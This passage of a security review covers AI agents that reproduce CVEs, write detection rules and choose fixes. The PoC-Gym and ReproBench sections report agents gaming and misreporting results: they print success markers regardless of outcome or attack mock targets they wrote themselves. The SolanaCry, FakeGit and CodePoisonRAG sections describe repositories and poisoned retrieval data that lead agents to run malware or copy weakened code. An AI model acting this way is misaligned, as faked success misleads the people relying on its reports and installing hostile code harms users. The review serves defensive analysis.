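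Vulnerabilities in devices such as routers and cameras are much harder to confirm this way. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models only a CVE number and asked them to find the device's built-in software, run it without the device, and trigger the flaw. Each model tried 30 vulnerabilities three times, for 450 runs in total. In 204 runs (45.3%), the agent attacked an imitation it had written itself. Some agents didn't look for the real software. For one Xiaomi vulnerability, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the software was unavailable and wrote a mock server in Python. In the remaining run, the agent checked Xiaomi's website and found the file there.

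| Study | Models | Sample | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | o3 and o4-mini | 841 CVEs in open projects | 428 (51%) |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Several, GPT-4o best | 102 chosen CVEs | 71 (70%), some with human help |
| Nguyen and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 110 Linux CVEs with a public PoC | 60 (54.5%) |
| He and colleagues | GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two others | 150 pairs of a device CVE and a model | 8 (5.3%) |

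In the device study, GLM-5.2 accounted for five of the eight successes, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one each. The researchers attribute GLM-5.2's results to its persistence in looking for the real software and its better backup plans. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on all four samples. But the study found that stronger models did not necessarily use fewer imitations, which is a reason not to assume that newer models would also report failures more honestly.

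### When the code prints success anyway

PoC-Gym, a system that writes exploits for Java programs, shows that a success message can be misleading. In *POC-GYM*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested it on 20 vulnerabilities with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b. The exploit had to finish without an error and print an agreed marker, and the prompt told the model to print the marker only after checking that the attack had worked. The researchers then recorded which lines of the program had run.

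In 338 runs, 116 exploits looked successful, but 51 of them (44%) were false successes that had not reached the vulnerable code. In most runs, the researchers gave the model a suspected path through the program, from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation, and accepted an exploit only if it reached that operation.

| | Without a suspected path | With a suspected path |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 60 | 278 |
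| Looked successful | 52 (87%) | 64 (23%) |
| Reached the vulnerable code | 22 (37%) | 43 (15%) |

The stricter check lowered the share of false successes from 58% to 33%. False successes remained partly because a model had chosen the suspected paths, and some of those paths were wrong.

The false successes included these:

- **A message that did not depend on the result.** A PoC for Apache Dubbo, a framework for connecting services, checked whether the attack had created a test file. It then printed a success message even if the file was missing.
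- **A simulated flaw.** A PoC for plexus-archiver, which unpacks archives, contained its own unsafe unpacking routine and attacked that. It never called the real one.
- **Normal use.** An attack on Plexus-utils should have smuggled in a command that created a file. The PoC created the file by calling an ordinary function with legitimate values.

Even 65 may be too high, because a program can run vulnerable code without triggering the flaw. The researchers' final check did not require the exploit to fail on the patched version. That requirement would have caught some of these cases.

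A success test written by a model can be just as weak. One of CVE-GENIE's examples is CVE-2024-4340, a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that reads database commands. Deeply nested brackets make the library call itself until Python stops it with a "RecursionError". The model's first test only checked the output for that word, so a program that just printed it would have passed. After a reviewing model flagged this problem, the second test also checked that the installed version was vulnerable and that the error came from sqlparse's own code.

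That test is good for an exploit the agent wrote itself, but it would be unsafe for a stranger's PoC because it runs the exploit in its own Python process, where hostile code could alter the test or forge the error. The program that decides whether the attack worked should run somewhere the PoC can't reach.

*Ulysses* (2026) describes a system for web applications that judges an exploit by its observed effect on a running target. A separate agent writes a script to reproduce the attack only after the system has detected that effect. The researchers then rerun the script to check whether the effect returns.

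### Repositories written for agents

In October 2026, the security company AIR Security reported SolanaCry, a fake starter kit for building applications on the Solana blockchain. *Никаких эксплойтов, только README* (Antipov, 2026) describes how an agent asked to build a Solana application might search for a template, find this repository at the top of the results and follow its README. The repository had 286 stars, and its README contained a command that downloaded a script and ran it without first saving it as a file. SolanaCry was not a PoC, but the same trick would work in one.

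The script installed NetSupport Manager, a legitimate program that administrators use to control computers remotely. This let the attacker control the screen, copy files and run commands. The attacker had turned off the program's visible notifications and set it to start with Windows. Thirteen of the 14 installed files were genuine, signed components, and the other contained the attacker's settings, so checking signatures would not have exposed the attack.

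The evidence shows that the attacker targeted agents, but it does not confirm that any agent installed the program. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware*, implies that some did. AIR Security presented no confirmed thefts, and Antipov names no infected user. The download address had stopped working by the time the researchers examined it, so they recovered the script from a web archive. Real infections are still possible, particularly because the installer deleted its command history.

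*FakeGit Malware* (Blake, 2026) describes a larger campaign, FakeGit, that used about 7,600 repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills, which are add-on instructions and scripts for AI agents, or as MCP servers, which connect agents to other software. Island, the company that uncovered the campaign, counted over 14 million downloads of the campaign's files, though this is not a count of victims.

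Island also ran a limited test of Claude Code on the campaign. Techzine reports that the agent copied a malicious repository and downloaded its files, then noticed suspicious signs and stopped before the malware started. The researchers warned that this does not show how reliably agents detect such attacks. In the 0DIN demonstration, Claude Code did run the hostile command, but that was also an experiment and not an attack on a real user, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026).

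Security scanners may miss malicious code. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) describes 487 repositories with copies of popular skills. The copies worked as advertised but also installed a password stealer, and three scanners passed them.

AIR Security's researchers recommend that agents ask the user for confirmation before running any command that downloads and executes code. This helps only if the user understands the command. SolanaCry's command assembled the download address from several fragments, so a user who glanced at it would not have seen a suspicious link. Running the code in isolation protects the user even when both they and the agent miss the danger.

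### A safe way to run a PoC

The agent can follow this procedure after it has inspected the repository and its dependencies. For the image library, it would run the exploit against version 1.4.1, which the maintainers list as vulnerable, and version 1.4.2, which has the fix.

1. **Create a disposable machine.** A virtual machine is safer than a container, because containers share the core of the host's operating system and flaws such as CVE-2019-5736 in runC have let attackers escape from them. The machine should have no folders in common with the host. The team should delete it after the run, including after a run that seemed harmless.

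2. **Keep credentials off it.** This means no SSH keys, cloud access keys, browser profiles or real customer data. The agent's own login for its language model belongs outside the machine too. The agent can send commands in and read text back, and it should treat that text as untrusted, since a PoC can print instructions for an AI as easily as it can print an error.

3. **Fix every dependency.** The agent should record the exact version and checksum of each package it has inspected. It can then copy those files onto the machine and install them from there. Otherwise the installer might fetch a newer, malicious release, or replace the vulnerable version with a patched one, as CVE-GENIE's agents did by mistake.

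4. **Block outbound traffic before installing anything.** The machine running the PoC should be able to reach only the test targets. A list of trusted websites is not a good substitute, because ChocoPoC fetched its malware from a legitimate mapping service. If an exploit needs the target to connect back to a server, the team can put one inside the isolated network. Some malware stays quiet when it has no connection, so an uneventful run does not show that the PoC is safe.

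5. **Build two targets.** They should have the same settings and differ only in the fix. The agent should confirm the version of each and check that the software is running and can open an ordinary image.

6. **Write the success test first.** The test should come from the maintainers' advisory, and it should measure what happens on the target. If the flaw lets an attacker read private files, the tester can put a random secret in such a file and see whether the exploit retrieves it. If the flaw lets an attacker run code, the exploit can try to create a file with a random name on the target. Nguyen and colleagues go further and restrict agents to a fixed set of checks, such as whether a user has gained administrator rights, so that an agent cannot invent a test that its own exploit is bound to pass.

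7. **Run the exploit against both targets, several times.** The agent should restore each target to its original state between runs. Some of the tests in the NICE study passed on one system and failed on another, so a single result can mislead.

| Vulnerable target | Patched target | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works | Attack fails | The PoC triggers the flaw |
| Attack works | Attack works | The PoC uses a different hole, the test is faulty or the fix is incomplete |
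| Attack fails | Attack fails | The PoC is broken or the target is set up wrongly |
| Attack fails | Attack works | Someone has mixed up the targets, or the result is unstable |

Running a PoC against two targets also exposes most of the tricks from the PoC-Gym study. A PoC that always prints success, or that attacks its own imitation of the flaw, behaves the same way on both.

The team can also use the procedure to test the blog post's claim that the image library's default build blocks the attack. They could build version 1.4.1 with and without the supposed protection. If the exploit works only on the unprotected copy, the claim holds for this exploit, though a better one might still get past the protection.

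Nguyen and colleagues had a second model run each finished test and judge the result, then reviewed 12 of the accepted cases by hand. All 12 were genuine, but with so small a sample, up to about a fifth of the accepted cases could still have been wrong.

### What a failed run shows

Suppose a team skips the paired targets, runs a PoC once against a copy of its own server, and nothing happens. The following calculation uses illustrative numbers, not measured ones:

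- Before the test, the team thinks there is an 80% chance that the server is vulnerable.
- There is a 50% chance that the PoC works at all. This is roughly the share of React2Shell exploits that VulnCheck approved.
- A working PoC succeeds against a vulnerable server 95% of the time.
- No PoC appears to succeed against a safe server.

Imagine 1,000 such cases, each with a different server and a different PoC. In 800 of them the server is vulnerable, and in 400 of those the PoC works. It succeeds in 380. The attack therefore fails in 420 cases with a vulnerable server and in all 200 cases with a safe one. Out of 620 failures, 420 involve a vulnerable server, which is 68%. As a formula:

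P(vulnerable | failure) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.95) / [0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.95) + 0.2] = 0.42 / 0.62 ≈ 0.68

The failed run has lowered the probability only from 80% to 68%. Other tests would lower it by different amounts.

| Result | Chance that the server is vulnerable |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 80% |
| One PoC fails once | 68% |
| The same PoC fails twice | 67% |
| Two independent PoCs each fail once | 52% |
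| A PoC that the team has already seen work fails once | 17% |

Rerunning the same PoC is nearly useless, because a broken one fails every time. The probability never drops below two thirds, however often the team runs it. A second PoC helps more, but only if someone wrote it independently of the first.

Testing the PoC on a known vulnerable target first helps most, because it removes the main doubt about a failure. The 17% is still somewhat optimistic, because a server in use may have settings that block this particular exploit without fixing the vulnerability, and the SQLite records showed that a PoC can fail before it reaches the relevant code.

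With these numbers, an agent that closed the ticket after one failed run of an untested PoC would leave a vulnerable server unpatched about two-thirds of the time.

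## Writing detection rules from exploit code

A team can base a detection rule on an exploit that works on a test target, because it shows what an attack looks like. If the exploit never worked, the rule may look for something that no successful attacker sends. Such a rule can still raise many alerts, because attackers often send broken exploits to real systems. A rule is more reliable if it looks for the condition that the patch removes, and if the team tests it on a confirmed exploit, a variant and normal traffic.

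### From a PoC to a rule

Rules for the programs Suricata and Snort examine network traffic, Sigma rules search logs, and YARA rules look for patterns in files. Writing a network rule for a flaw in a web application usually takes six steps. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) describes a similar process at GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet.

1. **Obtain a PoC.** Teams search GitHub, security blogs and exploit databases.
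2. **Validate it.** The PoC should work on a vulnerable target and fail on a patched one.
3. **Capture the traffic.** Encryption hides the contents of most web requests, so the recording and the finished rule both need a point where the traffic is readable, such as just behind the server that decrypts it.
4. **Choose the invariant part.** An attacker can freely change the command, the file names and the browser name in a request. The rule should look for the parts that the flaw requires.
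5. **Write the rule.** It should name the protocol, the direction of the traffic and the field in which the pattern must appear.
6. **Test it.** The rule has to fire on attacks and stay silent otherwise.

React2Shell shows why the fourth step matters. By 8 December 2025, Rapid7's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) had recorded attempts that used the same technique as the working PoC of 4 December but ran different commands, including one that installed remote-control software. A rule that matched the PoC's original command would have missed these attempts.

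### How a broken exploit spoils a rule

A non-functional PoC usually gets some detail of the attack wrong, such as a path or field name. A rule that requires the incorrect detail will miss real attacks. It will also raise false alarms if that detail occurs in ordinary traffic.

According to Datadog, the first public PoC for React2Shell did not work and put its payload in fields called `$ACTION_REF_0` and `$ACTION_0:0`. React uses field names like these in ordinary web forms, so a rule based on the names alone would fire whenever somebody submitted such a form. It would also miss the working exploits that used other fields.

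A working exploit can mislead too, because it may contain parts that the flaw does not need. Many React2Shell exploits used the JavaScript property `__proto__`, and some defenders assumed that blocking this word would protect them. Trend Micro pointed out that the smallest working exploit doesn't contain it. Trend Micro also lists `resolved_model` and `constructor:constructor` among the patterns that a rule must block, but the smallest exploit contains only the first, so a rule that required both patterns rather than either one would miss it.

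Several PoCs may all have copied the same mistake, so comparing them is of limited help. h0wdy and hrbrmstr treat an unusual pattern that appears in every PoC as a warning sign, but working exploits for the same flaw also share patterns that the flaw requires. The patch is a better guide to which patterns are necessary.

### GreyNoise's two Cisco cases

In July 2025, h0wdy had to write a label for traffic that exploited CVE-2025-20337, a flaw in Cisco's Identity Services Engine, which controls access to company networks. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports, had published an analysis of an attack that used this flaw together with CVE-2025-20281. The analysis did not make clear which CVE number belonged to which flaw.

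h0wdy found PoCs on GitHub that named CVE-2025-20281 but wondered whether they really exploited the other flaw, because they didn't match ZDI's analysis. They sent their request to a different endpoint, `/ers/sdk#_`. Their payload was a form for creating a user account, with the attacker's command inside the user's name, and looked nothing like ZDI's example. Researchers at VulnCheck cleared up which flaw was which. h0wdy thought the search could have taken a whole day without their help.

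A rule based on this PoC might not even have detected the PoC. Web clients normally send the server only the part of a URL before the "#", so a rule that looked for the full path would probably never fire.

The second case came from GreyNoise's own traffic a day later. A request seemed to exploit CVE-2025-20188, a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE operating system that combines a login token built into the software with a way to upload files to restricted folders. The request contained a suitable token and a script meant to replace the device's startup settings and add an administrator. A comment in the script gave the CVE number.

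The upload path was `/aparchive/upload`, while the public PoC by the security company Horizon3 used `/ap_spec_rec/upload`. h0wdy reread Horizon3's analysis and found `/aparchive/upload` in a sample of the device's configuration, where both paths relied on the same two scripts, so it was a real path and a plausible target. But Horizon3 explained that this endpoint works differently, so the file never reaches the device. The script would have failed anyway, because it contained Cisco commands but was labelled as a script for bash, a different command language.

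A rule based on `/aparchive/upload` would have detected this sender and missed Horizon3's working exploit. The case also complicates GreyNoise's recommendation to start from recorded attacks instead of PoC code, because a recorded request may come from a broken exploit.

The article doesn't describe any faulty rule that went into use, and two cases are too few to show how common the problem is. In both cases, h0wdy compared the exploit with the original research and then asked specialists. An assistant can make the same comparison, but it needs a way to ask a person about any difference it can't resolve.

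### Detecting attempts and detecting exploitation

Amazon Web Services (AWS) saw many attackers use React2Shell proof-of-concept exploits that do not work in practice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*. AWS concluded that the attackers cared more about speed than testing. Trend Micro also saw people scan websites with both valid and invalid exploits.

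A rule built on a broken exploit can therefore detect hostile activity. This has some value, since the same sender may try a working exploit next. But the alerts can also give a team false confidence in the rule, because it fires on real attackers while missing successful attacks.

Counts of attempts are weak evidence of how many attacks succeeded. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports 582 million rule hits between 3 and 11 December 2025. Several of the most common browser names in those requests belonged to security scanners, so some senders were probably checking for the flaw without planning an attack. Imperva (2025) recorded over 127 million requests to more than 87,000 sites in a week. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), however, describes a confirmed compromise. Several attackers exploited the same vulnerability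 within a short period, and one result was a defaced website.

Even an attack that uses the right technique can fail. Most of the attempts Trend Micro saw against Windows machines carried Linux commands. In at least two other cases, the attackers succeeded and installed suspicious files.

To find out whether an attack worked, a team needs evidence from the server. For React2Shell, Trend Micro suggests searching for cases where Node.js, the program that runs the web application, starts a command shell. Some legitimate applications do this too, so the team first has to learn what is normal on its own machines. An assistant should keep three kinds of alert separate:

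| What the tools recorded | What it supports | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A request from a known broken exploit | Somebody is looking for the flaw | Check what else the sender tried |
| A request that meets the flaw's conditions | A serious attempt | Check the server's version and logs |
| Such a request, followed by an unexpected shell or file | A probable compromise | Isolate the server and investigate |

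Cloudflare did something similar by using separate rules for exploits, for attempts to get around the first rule, and for scanners.

### How well language models write rules

Several studies from 2026 tested detection rules that language models wrote from different kinds of source material. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (Yamamoto and Katsurai, 2026) used attack requests, many of them rebuilt from public exploit code. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes an AWS system that uses Nuclei vulnerability scanner templates, which contain example attacks. *RuleAutoPilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used network traffic from malware.

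To generate Sigma rules, *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) trained small models on existing rules, while *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gave agents threat reports and logs. *GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) built a collection of more than 150,000 network rules and 50,000 YARA rules and used it to generate rules for Snort and Suricata.

| Study | Rules | Main result |
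|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and Katsurai | Suricata | Detected 81.5% of attacks on 281 CVEs, with no false alarms on 281 normal samples |
| Garg and colleagues | AWS's own format | A second model acting as judge cut false positives by 67% |
| Ur Rehman and colleagues | Suricata | F1 of 0.539 on 1,296 recordings, and 0.656 with Claude Opus 5 on 200 of them |
| Davaslioglu and Kompella | Sigma | Overall score of 8.17, against 7.88 for the best general model |
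| Chakraborty and colleagues | Sigma and KQL, a Microsoft query language | Best score 0.637 out of 1, by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Hadi and colleagues | Snort and Suricata | Detection of unseen attacks rose from 45% to 87.4%, and false positives fell from 8.5% to 2.3% |

The scores are not comparable. Ur Rehman and colleagues use F1 to measure how closely a rule's alerts match those of a rule written by experts. Chakraborty and colleagues awarded 35% of their score for intermediate steps, such as finding the right report. Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 57% of the points available for the finished rules alone.

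None of these studies appears to have tested what a model does with an exploit known to be broken, and some of their methods would probably accept one. Yamamoto and Katsurai checked each attack on an imitation server written by the model, which answered at whatever path the attack used, so even an invented path would have existed there. They also measured detection on the same requests used to generate the rules, so a rule for a false exploit would have counted as a success. In the same comparison, RuleXploit, an earlier system that works from exploit code, detected 72.7% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 5.3% of the normal samples.

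The AWS judge is more promising, because it estimates whether a rule targets "a feature that correlates with the vulnerability rather than the vulnerability itself". However, it compares the rule with the vulnerability's description, which may contain the same mistake. AWS also runs many of its rules on real web traffic and accepts a rule if more than 70% of the addresses sending matching traffic have a bad reputation. A rule for a broken exploit could easily pass this check, since known attackers send broken exploits too.

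*Beyond the Syntax* tested adding PoCs directly to the model's input. The system looked for a PoC and passed it to the model without running it. This raised the average share of Snort rules with valid syntax from 67% to 75%, but models that could not handle long inputs did worse. Ten specialists then reviewed rules from the best of the 27 models. Only 37.5% of their judgements were approvals, and they often rejected rules for being too general. One rule meant to detect attacks on SSH, a remote login service, examined file-sharing traffic instead. The models were open ones and are now fairly old, so newer models may do much better.

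A second model may not catch such errors. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) uses one model to write Sigma rules and another to criticise them, and notes that the critic is not designed to handle hallucinations. In *GRIDAI* (2025), the prompt describes the supplied payload as attack traffic, so the model has little reason to check whether the attack works.

To test this directly, researchers could give a model the patch, a working PoC and a broken PoC for each of perhaps 100 vulnerabilities, and ask it to write detection rules. They could then count how many of the rules detect the working exploit and how often the model reports that the broken PoC doesn't work.

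### Two rules for the image library

Suppose the flaw in the image library is in how it handles the number of colours that an image file declares. Vulnerable versions accept any number, and if the number is above 256, they write past the end of a memory area. Version 1.4.2 rejects files that declare more than 256 colours. A company's website uses the library to process uploaded photographs.

A non-functional PoC sends its image to `/api/v1/decode`, a path that its author invented. An assistant could write two different rules:

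- **Rule A** fires on any request to `/api/v1/decode`.
- **Rule B** fires on any uploaded image that declares more than 256 colours.

The company tests both on 1,000 requests from its network. These numbers are invented.

| Traffic | Requests | Rule A fires | Rule B fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Variants of the working exploit | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Broken exploit | 40 | 40 | 0 |
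| Normal traffic | 950 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 11 |

Rule A misses all 10 working attacks. It also raises 20 false alarms because an unrelated program on the network uses the path that the rule matches. Rule B misses one attack, in which the sender compressed the image so that the rule could not read it. It also raises two false alarms on images whose unusual layout it misreads.

Which rule scores higher depends on whether the company counts every hostile request or only working exploits. Rule A detects 40 of the 50 hostile requests (80%) and Rule B only 9 (18%), but Rule A detects none of the working exploits and Rule B detects 90%. Rule A would get a perfect score if the company tested it only on traffic from the PoC it was based on.

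The company could keep Rule A as a low-priority sign of scanning, after excluding the unrelated program. Rule B deserves a quick response, but it cannot show that an attack succeeded, because it would also fire if somebody sent the same image to a server with version 1.4.2, which would reject the file.

### Acceptance tests

Before a team uses a rule, the rule should pass four tests.

1. **It fires on a confirmed exploit.** The team should replay the exploit's traffic in the same security tool that will run the rule. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), one set of rules fired on 31 of 50 attacks in a prototype but only 15 of 50 in a real log-search system.

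2. **It fires on a variant.** The tester should change everything that the flaw does not require, such as the command, the file name and the order of the fields. The variant then has to work on the vulnerable target, or the test shows nothing. A rule made from one example tends to be too narrow. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) found this when an agent wrote a rule for malicious email from a single message and the researchers compared it with a human-written rule.

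3. **It stays silent on normal traffic.** A rule can sound reasonable and still fail here. In *Trident* (2026), Google's Gemini turned a suspicious behaviour into a malware rule, which then flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless programs. The sample also has to be large. If a rule stays silent on 10,000 normal uploads, its true rate of false alarms could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 a day on a site with a million daily uploads.

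4. **It traces to the patch.** For each pattern in the rule, the assistant should name the change in the patch that makes the pattern necessary. The limit of 256 colours passes this test, and the path `/api/v1/decode` does not. A pattern that fails can stay only if it reduces false alarms without hiding a variant.

The team should store the exact version of the PoC with the rule. If somebody later shows that the PoC never worked, the team can find every rule based on it.

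Network rules can't reliably detect attacks on some flaws. Yamamoto and Katsurai found that attacks which bypass a login often look like ordinary requests. When Garg and colleagues tried their system on ten vulnerabilities described in plain prose, it wrote eight rules, and reviewers rejected four. The most common reason was that no rule for web requests could have detected the attack. An assistant needs to be able to report that a flaw has no good rule, so that the team can look for evidence in the server's logs and patch sooner.

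## Getting a safe fix

A detection rule can warn a team about attacks, but it doesn't fix the vulnerability. The safest fix is normally a release that the maintainers name in their own advisory and publish through the official package registry. An assistant that answers from memory may name a version or package that doesn't exist, which a registry lookup catches. A malicious release already in the registry would pass that check, so the team also has to inspect and test the update.

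### Five kinds of bad advice

| Kind | Example for the image library | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A version that does not exist or lacks the fix | "Upgrade to 1.4.9", when the newest release is 1.4.2 | The installation fails, or the flaw remains |
| An invented package | A separate "security" package that nobody has published | The installation fails, or fetches whatever an attacker has since put there |
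| A malicious download | A "patch" that arrives by email | The attacker gains access |
| A harmful workaround | Running the image service as administrator so that it can restart after a crash | The next attack does more damage |
| A change for a flaw that does not exist | Editing working code because of a fabricated record | Wasted work, and perhaps a new bug |

One of the false SQLite records named a release that supposedly contained the fix, but Berger found that the fix was invented. An agent that upgraded to that release could have reported the imaginary flaw as fixed.

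### Wrong versions

In Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded*, GPT-5 made 36,870 upgrade recommendations without access to a registry, and 27.76% of them were for versions that did not exist. The share was only 1.69% when the model stated high confidence, compared with 47.38% when it stated low confidence, but fewer than 4% of its recommendations were high-confidence.

The recommendations date from June to August 2025, according to Digital Today. Sonatype's follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, found that the best newer models invented only about one version in 16, but the newest models advised no change for about a third of packages, up from about 17% for earlier models. Most of those packages had no known flaws, but the most cautious models left 800 to 900 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities in place. Sonatype sells the live package data it recommends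 as the remedy.

A recommended version can also exist but be dangerous. GPT-5's advice made 345 components less secure. The model also recommended releases of the packages `color` and `color-string` that attackers had hijacked. The hijacking happened after the model's training ended, so the model had presumably guessed the version numbers.

Agents choose vulnerable versions in real projects too. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to the packages that GitHub projects use. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was already available for about 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents and people may have had different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that agents choose worse.

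### Invented packages

Researchers call it package hallucination when a model names a package that does not exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can ask popular models many programming questions, collect the package names they invent, and register one with malicious code inside. If a model later gives a developer the same name, the developer's installer fetches the attacker's package. The attack is easy because anyone with an email address can upload to npm or to PyPI, the main registry for Python, and neither reviews first uploads.

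The usual baseline is a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, which generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same questions, again without a registry lookup.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| Commercial models in the baseline, average | 5.2% |
| Open models in the baseline, average | 21.7% |
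| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

Commercial models had improved only slightly, while the one open model had caught up with them. The newer models may have seen the questions in training, which would make their rates look too low. But none of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026.

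All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Such attacks still seem to be rare. Of 2,282 invented names, somebody registered 25 within about six months, and one of those packages is known to have carried malware. The list of shared names was accidentally public during that time. This had no detectable effect, but the study could have detected only a large one. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

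Models make the same mistake with GitHub repositories. Spira, Cohen and colleagues found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) that models given only a project's name invented the owner for 92% of recent trending repositories. An attacker could register some of the resulting addresses.

Invented packages are probably a smaller problem for security fixes than invented versions, because a fix normally updates a package that the project already uses. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents added a new package. An assistant that recommends a new package as a security fix should therefore explain why updating the existing one is not enough.

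### What a registry lookup can fix

The system can look up text in the registry and give it to the model before it answers, or ordinary code can check the answer against the registry afterwards.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested the first approach on eight small open models. The average share of invented packages fell from 29.7% to 18.1%. It fell for Python, Ruby and Rust but rose by 12.7 percentage points for JavaScript, perhaps because of how the system searched npm. Putting made-up package names into the questions raised the rate of invented packages by up to 45 points. A false advisory that names an invented package could have the same effect.

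The second approach is more dependable because the model cannot ignore the check. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built a tool that intercepts every package an agent tries to add and blocks the change if the package is missing from the registry or the version is out of date. Without the tool, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With it, the agents switched to the newest release in 93% and 96% of such cases, respectively. DeepSeek sometimes mistook the tool's correction for a prompt injection because the correction named releases newer than the model's training data.

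However, always requiring the newest release is risky. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) recounts that on 31 March 2026, someone used a compromised account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular npm package. An agent told to use the newest release might have installed one. For a security fix, a better rule is to use a release that the maintainers list as fixed, in the branch the team already runs.

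Checking that a package exists also misses names that an attacker has already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 179 package suggestions as probable inventions, but about half of those names existed on PyPI. Some were merely confusing, such as `skimage`, which programmers write in their code even though the package they need to install is `scikit-image`. *PackMonitor* (2026) prevents a model from writing any package name that is not on an approved list. This reduced invented names to zero, but the protection depends on the quality of the list.

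*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) recommends checking the name, source and version together before anything runs. Sharma and colleagues report that such a check caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios.

### Fake patches

In late 2023, attackers emailed WordPress site owners about a critical vulnerability, CVE-2023-45124. Wordfence's *PSA* explains that this was not a valid CVE number at the time. The email linked to an imitation of the WordPress website, which offered a "patch" plugin that created an administrator account for the attackers.

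According to Vumetric's *Fake WordPress security advisory pushes backdoor plugin* (2023), the imitation site also had reassuring signs of popularity, including a probably inflated count of 500,000 downloads and fake reviews claiming the patch had rescued users' sites. After installation, the plugin hid itself from the list of installed plugins.

Looking up the CVE number would have exposed the fraud. Within days, a search would also have found warnings such as Patchstack's *Fake CVE Phishing Campaign Tricks WordPress Users Into Installing Malware* (3 December 2023) and CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Fake CVE Phishing Campaign Targeting WordPress* (5 December 2023). The attacker wrote both the email and the page it linked to, so an assistant that read only those two sources would have found that they agreed.

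A similar campaign in April 2025 targeted users of WooCommerce, a plugin for online shops. ThaiCERT's *WooCommerce Plugin Users Targeted by Phishing Campaign Impersonating Fake Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes emails that warned of an invented flaw and offered a "critical patch", which installed a back door. Patchstack considered it a variant of the 2023 campaign.

These attacks depended on getting people to leave the official source. An agent that installs updates only from the official registry would avoid them, but it could still install a hijacked release such as the malicious versions of axios.

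### Fixed code with the protection removed

An assistant may have to write a patch itself, for instance when the maintainers have not released one. It may then retrieve examples of fixed code to imitate. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, show how an attacker can corrupt such a collection:

1. The attacker chooses a task that programmers often need, such as letting users download a log file, and finds code that does it safely.
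2. The attacker removes the protection and keeps everything else. In one example, the safe code confined the requested file to the log folder. The altered code only trimmed spaces from the file name, so a user could request files outside the folder.
3. The attacker adds a comment saying that the code is safe, for example that it validates all file paths. The comment may also help the code rank higher when a question mentions security.

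The researchers added 85 altered items, one for each test question, to a collection of 12,053 genuine ones, making 0.7% of the total altered. Every altered item appeared among the top three results for its question. Three small open models then wrote code with the attacker's chosen weakness for 80% to 93% of the questions. Adding security advice to the prompt reduced this to between 40% and 71%.

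The attacker would first have to get the altered code into a public collection that the victim uses. The study relied on another language model to judge which answers were vulnerable, and it did not test any large commercial models.

The test resembles patch advice in that the collection consisted of code from real vulnerability fixes, and an assistant repairing a file-download function might well search for the same kind of text. But the models in the study wrote new functions from a description. Someone who asks for a patch already has the old code, and comparing it with the patch can show that a check is missing or has been removed. Testing the patch against the original exploit would also reveal a repair that does not work, but not a different weakness that came with the copied code, so someone has to read the patch as well.

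### Checking a fix

If an assistant recommends that the company update the image library from version 1.4.1 to 1.4.2, the company should do these checks before installing the update on a working server.

1. **Confirm the release.** The assistant should take the package name and fixed version from the maintainers' advisory and look up exactly those in the official registry. For a Linux package, it should use the distribution's advisory and registry instead.

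2. **Match it to the upstream commit.** The advisory may link to the commit, or code change, that fixes the flaw, and the assistant should confirm that the source code for 1.4.2 includes it. It should then compare that source code with the package in the registry, because the two can differ. A backported fix may have a different commit number, so there the assistant has to look for the changed lines.

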